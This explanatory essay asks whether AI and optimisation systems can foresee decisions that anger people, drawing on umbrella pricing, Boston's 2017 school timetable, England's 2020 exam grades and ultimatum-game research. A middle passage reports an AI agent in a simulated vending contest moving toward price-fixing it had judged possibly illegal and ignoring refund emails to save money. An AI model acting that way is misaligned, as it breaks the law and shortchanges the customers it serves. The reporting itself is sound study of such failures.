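# Social Intelligence in AI Decision-Making: Whether Machines Can Foresee and Avoid Solutions That Anger People

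## What it means for a machine to take social context into account

Social intelligence in people is the ability to understand others and act well among them. For an AI system that makes or recommends decisions, the term more narrowly means predicting how the people affected will react and taking those reactions into account when choosing. Software already sets prices and draws up timetables, and a plan that solves the stated problem can still fail because people refuse to accept it.

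Suppose a shop's pricing program raises the price of umbrellas when it rains. The shop makes more profit on each umbrella, but some customers pay, complain and stop coming, and after a few months the shop earns less than before.

The program did what the owner set it to do, which was to maximize the day's profit. The quantity a system is set to maximize or minimize is called its objective function. The owner could have added a constraint, a condition that every acceptable solution must meet even if meeting it worsens the objective, such as "never charge more than $12", but she added none. Her customers have preferences, meaning what a person would choose or rank higher among the options. Someone caught in a downpour buys an $18 umbrella because they prefer it to a wet coat. The till records that preference but not the customer's resentment.

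The customers resent the breach of a social norm, a shared and usually unwritten rule about what is appropriate in a given situation. Here the rule is that a shop should not take advantage of bad weather. If the resentment spreads or people organise around it, the shop faces backlash, which is organised or widespread opposition from the people a decision affects. The shop may also lose legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that its decisions should be accepted. A customer who thinks $18 is too high but that the price is the shopkeeper's business still accepts her right to set it.

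Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, found that 82% of the Canadians they surveyed thought it unfair for a hypothetical hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a storm. Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, report that American shoppers are now angry about the high-tech ways retailers set prices, as well as the prices themselves. Legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026, and Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have restricted the use of shoppers' personal data to decide what they pay.

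### How an optimiser ranks options

An optimiser is a program that discards the options that break a constraint, scores the rest with an objective function and picks the one with the best score. Suppose umbrellas cost the shop $6 each. At $12 it sells 20 on a wet day and makes $120. At $18 it sells 14 and makes $168, so the program picks $18. Over four wet days a month, the higher price brings in an extra $192. But if it also drives away twenty regulars, each worth $10 a month in profit on other goods, the shop loses $200 a month. The program doesn't count that loss because its objective function includes only today's profit.

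This indifference does damage because the omitted things tend not to stay as they were. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a simple model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world, a machine's objective function covers only some of them, and resources are limited, so raising one attribute means lowering another. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled. Under further conditions, and if the minimum is low enough, the person ends up arbitrarily worse off.

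Their illustration is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each quantity 5, for a total of 20. An optimiser whose objective function includes only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each. If zero is the minimum, the other two fall to zero and the total is about 14. The total rises at first, then levels off and falls, so early results look like success. The same thing happens in the umbrella shop example, where the omitted attribute is customers' goodwill.

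An objective function can also score almost every option correctly and still fail because of one error. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. The machine's scores match the human ones for three settings, but it gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. Its agreement on the other three doesn't prevent the collision, because an optimiser chooses the option with the highest score.

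Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most examples of this kind of failure in earlier research are benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They also prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective ends in catastrophe. The shop owner's case is benign. She can add repeat business to the objective function, provided she knows that she could lose it and roughly how much she could lose.

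### What a social norm is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory, which defines a norm by what people expect of one another rather than as a common habit or a widely held opinion about right and wrong. A person has an empirical expectation when she believes that enough people in the relevant group follow the rule in situations of this type. She has a normative expectation when she believes that enough people think she ought to follow the rule and may punish her if she doesn't. People who follow a social norm prefer to conform on condition that they have both expectations.

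A shopkeeper is following a social norm if she keeps her umbrella prices the same in the rain because other shops do and because she believes her customers think she should. She would feel free to raise them if every other shop on the street did, or if she learned that nobody minded. Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm in this sense. Nearly everyone does it, but people would keep doing it even if they heard that their neighbours had stopped.

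Both expectations depend on the type of situation, so the same practice can be accepted in one trade and cause outrage in another. Durbin and D'Innocenzio note that Americans are used to changing prices for flights, hotel rooms and rides, but are upset when algorithms they don't understand shape their everyday spending. A program that learned from airline fares that customers tolerate changing prices could be wrong about everyday purchases.

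Bicchieri's account also implies that norms are hard for a machine to learn, because it cannot infer them from behaviour or private opinion alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of the Ik, whose starving hunters went out alone to avoid having to share their prey. An observer who only counted acts of sharing would have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, although the hunters were deliberately avoiding situations where it applied. Opinion polls can also mislead. In one survey, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. To predict how people will behave under a norm, a system needs information about what they believe about each other.

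Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood define norms differently from Bicchieri. They hold that a norm exists only where a significant proportion of the group actually has the corresponding attitude and a significant proportion knows this. Both accounts give the same result in the umbrella case, because customers do object to the price rise. They differ when people uphold a rule that few of them privately support. Bicchieri's account is more useful for foreseeing trouble in such cases, since people may still punish whoever breaks the rule.

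### The AI systems in question

The umbrella program could be a one-line formula. A large language model, by contrast, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. That text includes many complaints, apologies and quarrels about manners, so a model can learn a good deal about what people resent.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions, so that it shifts towards the actions that scored well. Developers also apply it to language models, with scores that come from people's rankings of the model's answers. Cross and colleagues describe the outcome as a partial encoding of human values.

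An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or editing code, in pursuit of a goal. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and the testing firm Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Within a year, the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

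### Four abilities

"Social intelligence" covers four abilities: knowing the norms, predicting how people will react, giving that prediction weight in the decision, and deciding in a way people accept. A machine can have any one of these without the others.

Suppose the owner connects a language model to the till. When she asks whether it is decent to charge more for umbrellas in the rain, it answers that many people would call it profiteering. It still answers $18 when she asks for the most profitable price today. The model can state the norm, but the norm doesn't affect the price it gives. It also may not be able to predict how many of this shop's customers would leave.

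A statistical program could produce that number without representing norms such as fairness. If it were fitted to five years of sales records, it might correctly forecast that twenty regulars will stop coming after a month of $18 umbrellas. It would probably do badly on a case unlike those in its records, such as the shop auctioning its last umbrella.

Weight is how much the predicted reaction counts against everything else in the objective function. Suppose the program maximises the extra profit from wet days minus *w* dollars for each regular it expects to lose. If *w* is 5, the twenty lost customers count for $100 against a gain of $192, and the program raises the price. If *w* is 10, they count for $200, and it keeps the price at $12, even though the forecast is the same. A program with a huge penalty for complaints but no ability to predict them might cut the price until it was giving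 umbrellas away. In a related, more general result, Cross and colleagues find that even an objective function that responds to every attribute people care about can lead to catastrophe under certain conditions.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Andon Labs' simulated contest between AI agents running vending businesses. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar coordination. This rule is a statute rather than an unwritten norm, but the example shows how a model can identify a rule and then give it too little weight. Claude also refunded customers only $8.54 across six runs, and in one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655 and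 still won, so an agent did not have to withhold refunds to win.

A year earlier, the agents had been too lenient with customers. Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profitability, and that none had made a meaningful profit. The agent in Anthropic's office gave discounts indiscriminately. Anthropic then put a second AI agent in charge of it as chief executive, with rules that included a minimum margin of 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, although the chief executive granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Supervision and rules produced the change, and nobody had to teach the first agent anything new about what customers like.

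Whether people accept a decision depends partly on who makes it and how openly. Suppose a shop sets its prices without software and posts a rule in its window that umbrella prices change only when the wholesale price does, along with the name of someone to complain to. Customers may accept an increase under that rule that they would have resented from a program, even though the rule contains no model of anybody's feelings. A program might take the norm into account, predict the reaction, weigh it sensibly and set the price at $12, and customers might still object that hidden software was deciding what they pay.

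### Three sources of anger

A system that predicts "anger" is predicting several different reactions. A customer who cannot afford $18 and walks home soaked is angry about a real harm. Another pays the usual $12, then learns that the program checked her purchase history before showing her a price. She has lost no money but is angry about how the decision was made. When the owner ends the 30% discount that members of the tennis club next door have had for years and charges everyone $12, the members are angry about losing an advantage.

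One way to tell these apart is to ask what would resolve each complaint. A cheaper umbrella would have kept the first customer dry. The second might accept the same price if the shop set it openly and without using her data. The club wants its discount back, and even a courteous explanation probably won't satisfy it.

People can get angry about a process even when it hasn't harmed them and their beliefs about it are false. Durbin and D'Innocenzio cite researchers who tracked prices at a grocery chain after it introduced digital shelf labels and found "virtually no surge pricing". Yet social media posts falsely imply that the labels Walmart is installing scan shoppers' faces or phones to set individual prices. Walmart's chief executive has publicly denied that the company uses the labels to raise prices based on the weather.

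A lost advantage is harder to separate from a harm, because it feels like one to the people who lose it. They measure gains and losses against the status quo, and Kahneman and colleagues point out that people judge fairness against familiar terms because those terms are normal, not necessarily because they are just. The tennis club's discount was one such familiar term. All three sources can contribute to a single protest, as they plausibly did in 2017, when Boston parents forced the withdrawal of a computer-made schedule of school start times. A forecast of how many people will be angry does not show how much each source contributes.

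## How optimisation produces plans that people reject

Most of Boston's school start times in 2017 dated from 1990, when the city sorted its public schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were supposed to trade times every five years, but they never did. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, found that over 74% of high-school students were starting before 8:00, although medical research links early starts to lost sleep and worse health in teenagers. Elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later than those in poorer ones.

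The buses made school start times hard to change. One bus can serve up to three schools in a morning if their start times are far enough apart, so changing one school's start time can break a chain of trips and require another bus. Transport already took more than 10% of the district's $1 billion budget. Staff drew the routes by hand, so nobody could say what a different timetable would cost. The district held a competition for a better method. Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won it with two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

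The team first optimised the routes without changing the start times. Their software draws up several sets of routes for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides, then picks the combination that lets buses move most easily from one school to the next. The resulting plan needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the hand-drawn routes. The district removed 50 buses in the first year and saved almost $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. It was still using the software two years later, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*. So Boston's families could accept an algorithm's plan, at least when it changed little about their mornings.

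### How the model chose start times

The second model gives every school exactly one start time from a list, such as every ten minutes between 7:30 and 9:30. It attaches costs to the possible choices. Some belong to a single school and time: a high school at 7:30 can carry a high cost because teenagers need sleep. Others belong to a pair of schools and their two times, because what one school does affects whether a bus can reach the other. The model then looks for the timetable with the lowest total:

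total cost = Σₐ ηₐ × Σ cₐ(S, t, S′, t′)

Here cₐ(S, t, S′, t′) is the cost, under aim *a*, of starting school S at time t and school S′ at time t′. The inner sum runs over all pairs of schools, and a single-school cost is the case S = S′. Policymakers give each aim *a* a weight, ηₐ.

For transport, the model makes a rough estimate of how well two schools can share buses by scoring pairs of their trips and adding up the scores, where lower is better. A pair scores −1 if a bus could start the second trip as soon as it finished the first. The score rises steadily to 0 as the gap between the trips grows to a set limit, and it is also 0 if one bus could not make both trips. The designers added another term to spread schools across the morning, because the pairwise scores alone tended to produce too few early and late starts.

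There are too many possible timetables to check them all, so the software starts from one, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the rest fixed, and repeats until it stops finding improvements. It does this from several starting points and keeps the best result.

Suppose such a model plans for a small district where one bus serves a high school that starts at 7:30 and an elementary school that starts at 8:30. The model adds 1 point for each bus and 1 point if the high school starts before 8:00, and it minimises the total. The current timetable scores 2. Starting both schools at 8:30 also scores 2, because it takes two buses. Swapping the schools' start times scores only 1, so the optimiser chooses that. The elementary school now starts at 7:30, and the objective function has no term for small children getting up an hour earlier.

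### The city's aims and the proposed timetable

Boston chose its aims after a consultation that began in 2016. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, it produced four:

- have as many high-school students as possible start after 8:00
- have as few elementary students as possible finish after 4:00
- give priority to schools with many special-education students
- put the savings on transport back into classrooms

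The district also wanted to achieve these aims equitably. The designers added local constraints, such as keeping large neighbouring high schools from letting out at the same time and crowding the same public transport stops. They explored tens of thousands of trade-offs between the aims before the district settled on a timetable.

The timetable was a large improvement by the measures the city had chosen. The first two rows below come from Bertsimas and colleagues. The other rows are figures that superintendent Tommy Chang gave to a group of parents, according to WGBH (2017).

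| | 2017 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| High-school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary students starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |

Estimates of the savings differ. Bertsimas and colleagues write that up to $18 million could be reinvested in classrooms. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, estimates up to $15 million in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. The abstract of *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* gives an additional $12 million a year. If "additional" means beyond the $5 million from the new routes, the total is about $17 million, which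 would explain part of the gap.

Chang presented the plan as a gain for racial equity, but it would have nearly closed the gap between the groups by making early starts more common for everyone. Even Black elementary students, whom the old timetable had treated worst, would have started before 8:00 more often. Goodman reports a more favourable figure from the district's own analysis, in which about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old timetable, 39% of white students and a smaller share of every other group started in that slot. The two sets of figures are compatible if high-school students received most of the starts between 8:00 and 9:00.

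### The reaction

The School Committee voted unanimously for the new policy on 6 December 2017, and the district announced each school's start time the next day. The vote committed Boston to the policy's aims, but parents learned what those aims meant for their own children only from the announcement. Daniel quotes a district statement saying it was confident the schedule would be better for most families.

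About 85% of schools (84% according to Goodman) would have changed their start times, with a median change of one hour. Some would have shifted by two hours or more, and Goodman mentions elementary students going from a 9:30 start to 7:15. Families with children of different ages faced up to three bus schedules, with morning departures spread over 90 minutes. Others would have had to pay for more after-school care. One father told WBUR (2017) that his children already ate lunch before 11:00 and asked whether they would be eating by 10:00.

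An online petition quickly passed 8,000 signatures. Some 80 people testified against the schedule at a School Committee meeting, where parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". Five city councillors asked for a delay. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed the plan, arguing that lower-income households have less flexibility and would struggle to adjust. District officials had expected some pushback but nothing on this scale, according to Scharfenberg's *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer*.

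On 22 December the district gave up the plan. West (2022) records that Chang was gone six months later, and that a year after the protest the City Council held a hearing on replacing the mayor-appointed School Committee with an elected one. By then the dispute over start times had become one over who should run the schools, which is a loss of legitimacy as well as a backlash.

Boston kept the bus routes, but Route Fifty reported in August 2019 that the city had made no sweeping change to its school start times. Boston had not revived the plan by 2021 either, since *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Martin and Zhen Lian, describes San Francisco's new timetable of that year as the first in the United States to come from optimisation.

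### What the objective left out

The optimisation could have taken disruption into account. In their technical appendix, Bertsimas and colleagues list "limiting change from the current bell times" among the aims they explored with the district. This requires only a positive penalty for any bell time that differs from a school's current one, and the district can choose how the penalty grows with the size of the change. If it grows with the square of the change, moving one school by two hours adds the same penalty as moving 64 schools by a quarter of an hour, so the optimiser will avoid long moves first.

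In the two-school district, suppose each school that changes its time adds a cost of *d*. Trading times now costs 1 + 2*d*, while the current timetable still costs 2. The optimiser makes the trade if *d* is below 0.5 and keeps the current timetable if *d* is above 0.5, just as the penalty for lost regulars decided the price in the umbrella shop.

Bertsimas and colleagues report no weight for disruption in the Boston plan, and the four aims don't include stability. A timetable that moves 85% of the schools, half of them by an hour or more, suggests that the weight was zero or very small. Chang told parents that a change of this kind had to affect most schools because they share buses. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the changes had to be so large. The designers could have plotted cost against disruption with the tools they had. If they did, they didn't publish the result, so nobody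 outside the project can tell how much of the benefit Boston could have had with half the disruption.

The aims also didn't include avoiding very early starts for young children. The city asked for later starts at high schools and earlier finishes at elementary schools. Both requests, along with the need to stagger the buses, push elementary schools towards earlier starts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes would predict this pattern. Ito points out in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the team could have added constraints to rule out extreme cases, such as a school day ending at 1:30 p.m., which particularly exasperated some parents.

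### Why the consultation gave no warning

The district had consulted many people. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a slide presentation to the School Committee three weeks before the vote, lists 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff who answered a survey, more than 300 community members at 17 events, over 100 students and 1,660 users of an online form. The slides give a total of about 20,000 people "engaged", but these groups add up to roughly half of that. The rest appears to be the "10K+" views of the district's website.

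Parents and staff who took the survey scored every start time between 7:00 and 9:30 from 1 to 7. The analysts rescaled each person's answers so that the favourite time counted as 1 and the least favourite as 0. This kept people who gave high marks to everything from distorting the average, but it also removed most of the information about how strongly people felt. A mother who slightly prefers 8:30 to 7:15 and a mother who would lose her job over a 7:15 start can end up with identical scores. The survey also had no question about how people felt about a change. Someone who has arranged work and childcare around 9:30 may not especially like that time but still be furious at losing it.

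The meetings had a different weakness, because they covered what parents valued but not what they would have to give up. The district correctly recorded that parents wanted high schools to start later. But in a Bay State Banner piece, parents and students working with the Boston Education Justice Alliance objected that nobody had asked them whether elementary schools should start earlier in exchange. A person can sincerely support later high school start times, fewer buses and more equity and still reject the only timetable that delivers all three.

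People may also not know what they want until they see a concrete plan. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer observe that stakeholders in the design of San Francisco's school zones struggled to state their preferences before they saw feasible zones. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested a related idea with language models. One model played a parent, principal or official with hidden preferences, and another used an optimiser to propose start times for ten schools. After a single exchange, the proposal was the best one for those preferences 17% of the time, even when the stakeholder model tried to explain everything at the outset. This rose to 65% after a conversation in which the stakeholder model could react to proposals. The simulated stakeholders had fixed preferences, so the experiment probably understates the difficulty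 with real parents, who change their minds.

Response rates were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. To keep a handful of answers from deciding a school's score, the analysts added three imaginary parents with average preferences to every school, which pulled the scores of schools with the fewest replies furthest towards the citywide average. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could not settle whether poorer households, with their different work schedules, want different school times for their younger children, the issue over which the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee opposed the plan.

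In the end the district gave the survey little influence. Parents disagreed even within schools. At one large elementary school with 76 responses, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it. A slide quotes a parent who suggested taking parental preference "largely off the table", and the district shifted its focus to the broader aims.

It also had a cost curve that seemed to justify this. The curve shows the fewest buses needed for each level of the preference score, which is the average of the rescaled survey answers across the district. On the chart, the score runs from about 35% to 55% and the number of buses from 400 to 800. The district would need 450 buses if it ignored preferences and chose start times only to save on transport. The number rises from there with the score, and Bertsimas and colleagues write that each extra point of satisfaction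 can require dozens of buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Their dollar figure looks high, since the first 50 buses saved about $100,000 each per year, but giving more people their favourite time is still expensive. The curve doesn't show the cost of keeping the existing start times. With the new routes, the existing timetable needed 530 buses, 80 more than the cheapest plan.

### Competing explanations

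Disagreement about the ideal start time can't by itself explain why the protest came when it did, because people already disagreed before December 2017. The designers said in 2019 that no timetable could have pleased most people, and the survey supports them as far as favourite times go. But the old timetable didn't give people their favourite times either. At the Boston Renaissance school, which started at 7:30, only 17% of parents named that time as their first choice, yet the citywide arrangement had lasted for 27 years. The new plan meant that thousands of families stood to lose an arrangement they had built their days around, and people tend to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. Bertsimas later said that those who favoured the status quo had the most to lose.

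Goodman blames the political process. In her view, the consultations never made clear how the shifts would change individual students' days, families had no chance to try out the model, and those unhappy with the result had no way to appeal. The timing supports her, since the school-by-school times came out the day after the vote. Karp, a Boston parent, made the same complaint in *BPS Parent* with a saying he had learned from a local activist: "You can't get to a good place in a bad way." Goodman doesn't claim a better process would certainly have saved the plan. She thinks people who lose from redistribution will probably object however officials explain it, and that if families had worked with an early version of the model, they might have chosen more stability and less equity.

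Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, co-signed a newspaper article against the plan in December 2017 but changed his mind after meeting its designers. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, although about 15% of families in the school system are white. Ito concluded that some families were defending an advantage. He also thinks that most people would have preferred the new schedule if they had understood what the algorithm was optimising for, and that the families who gained were less attentive than those who lost.

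The figures for early starts partly support him. White elementary students had the most to lose, since the share of them starting early would have risen from 10% to almost half. WBUR also found many high-school students and their parents celebrating the plan online. But a photograph of a meeting shows only the people who were able to attend. The civil rights groups' opposition is hard to explain as a defence of white privilege, and a parent who cannot be home at 1:30 has a real problem whether or not she understands the objective function. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) discusses Boston alongside the timetable that Netherlands Railways introduced in December 2006, whose first versions caused much unrest among employees. It argues that organisations should explain such plans in terms that lie outside the model, because non-experts cannot follow the optimisation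 itself. Such an explanation could have addressed the suspicion that Boston's plan was arbitrary, but parents would still have needed childcare.

San Francisco provided something close to a second trial in 2021, when it changed the times of all 133 of its schools with the help of Delarue, Lian and Martin and saved more than $5 million a year. This time the designers built a spreadsheet tool instead of presenting one best answer. Officials could set their own conditions and get a new timetable in under a minute, whereas Boston's software had needed half an hour. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that the tool showed the disruption to existing routines alongside costs and preferences, and that a majority of the elementary-school families and staff in a later survey approved of the changes. Their approval was mild, however. *Surprise?*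 (2023) gives an average satisfaction among families of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, and 2.98 among African American families.

The designers now explain Boston's failure much as Goodman does. Drossman and colleagues, including Martin, write that the plan failed because stakeholders felt excluded. San Francisco doesn't quite prove this, because other things had changed too. California had passed a law requiring later starts, so older students could not keep their old times. The schools were also teaching online because of the pandemic, which Delarue told UVA Darden was an opportunity to start with a clean slate. Families whose routines the pandemic had already disrupted had less of a status quo to defend. The better process, the attention to disruption and the lucky timing would all make a plan easier to accept, and their effects can't be separated using one city.

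### England's exam grades in 2020

Boston's optimiser could have produced a less disruptive plan if someone had changed one of its weights. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had a harder problem because it could meet its central aim only by overruling teachers' judgements of individual students.

The British government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic and asked Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be generous overall. For most A-levels, the exams that decide university entry, its model used the rankings and not the grades.

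The model first forecast how many students at each school should get each grade in a subject:

forecast share = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the previous three years. q is the share that national patterns would predict for this year's students from their exam results at 16, and p is the same prediction for the earlier students. Subtracting p from q adjusts for a stronger or weaker class. r is the proportion of students whose earlier results Ofqual could match. Suppose 10% of a school's biology students had been getting an A or better, and this year's class looks three percentage points stronger. If r is 1, the forecast is 13%, or about four students in a class of 30. If the teachers had given seven students an A, the top four in the ranking would get one and the other three would get a B, however good their work had been. A final step adjusted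 the grade boundaries to produce the intended national totals.

The method doesn't work for small classes because a few past results can't reliably predict new ones. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer and combined them with the method's grades for classes of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, so more of their students kept the teachers' generous grades. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 points at state comprehensives.

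Students received their results on 13 August 2020. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and about 2% were higher. Nationally, the share at A or better was 27.6%, up from 25.2% the year before, so the model had done well on its main aim. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades. Every student could keep the higher of the two grades, and the share at A or better rose to about 38%.

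Those percentages left Ofqual little room to tune the formula. If teachers' grades put about 38% of entries at A or better and the national total is limited to about 28%, roughly one entry in ten has to lose an A, whatever formula is used. A different formula could have changed which entries lost out, and perhaps been less unfair to strong students at schools with weak records. But Ofqual could not have avoided the losses without giving up the limit on the national total, a kind of constraint that Boston's planners did not face.

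The anger was also more personal than in Boston, where families had lost a convenient school start time. Some students in England had lost university places because of older students' results at the same school. As in Boston, people had approved the aims beforehand, with most respondents to Ofqual's public consultation in April supporting its aims for standardising grades. In September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told a parliamentary committee that it had been a fundamental mistake to believe the public would ever accept the arrangement.

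The government had good reason to suspect this before results day. Scotland had used a similar method, lowered about 125,000 results on 4 August and, after protests, restored the teachers' grades a week later. England's ministers responded by promising that students could appeal using their mock exam results, and released the calculated grades two days after Scotland had abandoned its own.

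## What makes people reject an efficient solution

Parents in Boston and students in England rejected plans that did well on aims the public had supported beforehand. Too much happened at once in both places for anyone to isolate the reason. Economists have studied rejection in a much simpler setting, where two people divide a sum of money, and found that people also reject outcomes that would leave them better off.

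### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. They each get their share if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount possible.

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first experiment, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, proposers offered 37% on average, and 7 of the 21 offered half. When the players returned a week later, the average offer was 32% and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

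Thousands of experiments followed. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that the average offer is 40% to 50% of the money and that responders almost always accept offers of that size. Acceptance falls as offers shrink and quickly approaches zero below 20%. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, pooled 875 offers from several countries and found that only about 4% were below 20%.

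Small stakes don't explain the refusals. In an Indonesian experiment by the economist Lisa Cameron, the largest sum equalled about three months' income, and Falk reports that responders were no more willing to accept a small share of it than of smaller sums. When players only imagined the money, they made less generous offers and refused more often. A machine trained on answers to hypothetical questions may therefore overestimate how often people refuse real offers.

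In 1985, Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton challenged the 1982 result with a two-round game. If the responder refused the first offer, the pot shrank from 100 pence to 25 and the responder made a counter-offer. If both players care only about money, the proposer should offer about 25 pence and the responder should accept, because the responder can't get more by refusing. The most common first offer was 50 pence. But when the responders became proposers, their most common offer was 25 pence, as the theory predicts.

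The instructions had told the players, in capital letters, that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. A quarter of the pot is also a fairly tolerable share. Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz replied with two versions of the game, in which the same theory predicts offers of 10% and 90%. Offers averaged 24% in the first version and 30% in the second. After the players swapped roles, the averages rose to 33% and 41%, so experience moved people towards an even split in both versions.

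Two-round games also show that responders aren't simply holding out for more. In experiments by Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth, responders refused 16% of 760 first offers. In 81% of those cases, they then proposed a split that gave them less money than they had just turned down.

Fear of refusal explains much of the proposers' generosity. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick tested a variant in which a responder who refused lost their own share, but the proposer kept theirs. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the offer that a purely selfish person would make. A machine that treats anger only as a threat to its own score would presumably act the same way when the people affected could not retaliate.

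### A formula for refusals

Fehr and Schmidt explain the refusals by assuming that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones behind. In a game with two players, a person's satisfaction is:

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the person's own payoff and y is the other player's. The second term is the other player's lead, if there is one, multiplied by α (alpha), which measures how much the person minds being behind. The third is the person's own lead, if there is one, multiplied by β (beta), which measures how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is between 0 and 1 and no larger than α.

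Suppose the players are splitting 10 coins, which they can cut into fractions, and the responder has an α of 1. An offer of 2 leaves the proposer with 8, a lead of 6, so the offer is worth 2 − 6 = −4 to her. She refuses it, because refusing is worth 0: both get nothing and nobody is ahead. An offer of 4 leaves the proposer ahead by only 2, so it is worth 4 − 2 = 2 and she accepts it.

The lowest offer *s* she will accept is worth 0 to her. Solving s − (10 − 2s) = 0 gives 10/3, or about 3.33 coins. For any α the threshold is 10α / (1 + 2α), which is 2.5 coins when α is 0.5 and about 4.44 when α is 4. The threshold is always below 5, so the formula predicts that nobody refuses an even split.

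β matters for the proposer. Handing over one coin costs him one coin and reduces his lead by two, so a proposer with a β above 0.5 prefers an even split to keeping more. He would offer half even to someone who could not refuse.

To use the formula, a machine has to represent what each person gets and what everyone else gets. It also needs an estimate of how α varies among the people concerned.

### Predicting refusals without avoiding them

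Suppose a machine plays the proposer and tries only to maximize its own coins. It has the exact distribution of α, but not the α of the responder it faces. If half of responders have an α of 0 and half an α of 1, only the first half accept an offer of almost nothing, so that offer earns about 5 coins on average. Both kinds accept an offer of 3.34, which earns 6.66, so the machine offers 3.34.

Now suppose 80% of responders have an α of 0. The safe offer still earns 6.66, but offering almost nothing now earns about 8. The machine therefore makes the insulting offer, even though it predicts as accurately as before that 20% of people will refuse it. It switches to this offer when responders with an α of 0 make up two thirds of the population.

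Fehr and Schmidt suggest a more realistic mixture, chosen to fit the ultimatum experiments: 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. With 10 coins, a selfish proposer has four offers worth considering.

| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Just above 2.5 | 60% | 4.5 |
| Just above 3.33 | 90% | 6.0 |
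| Just above 4.44 | 100% | 5.6 |

The proposer earns the most by offering about a third of the money, even though one responder in ten refuses that offer. Raising the offer enough to win over those responders would cost the proposer more than their acceptance would bring in.

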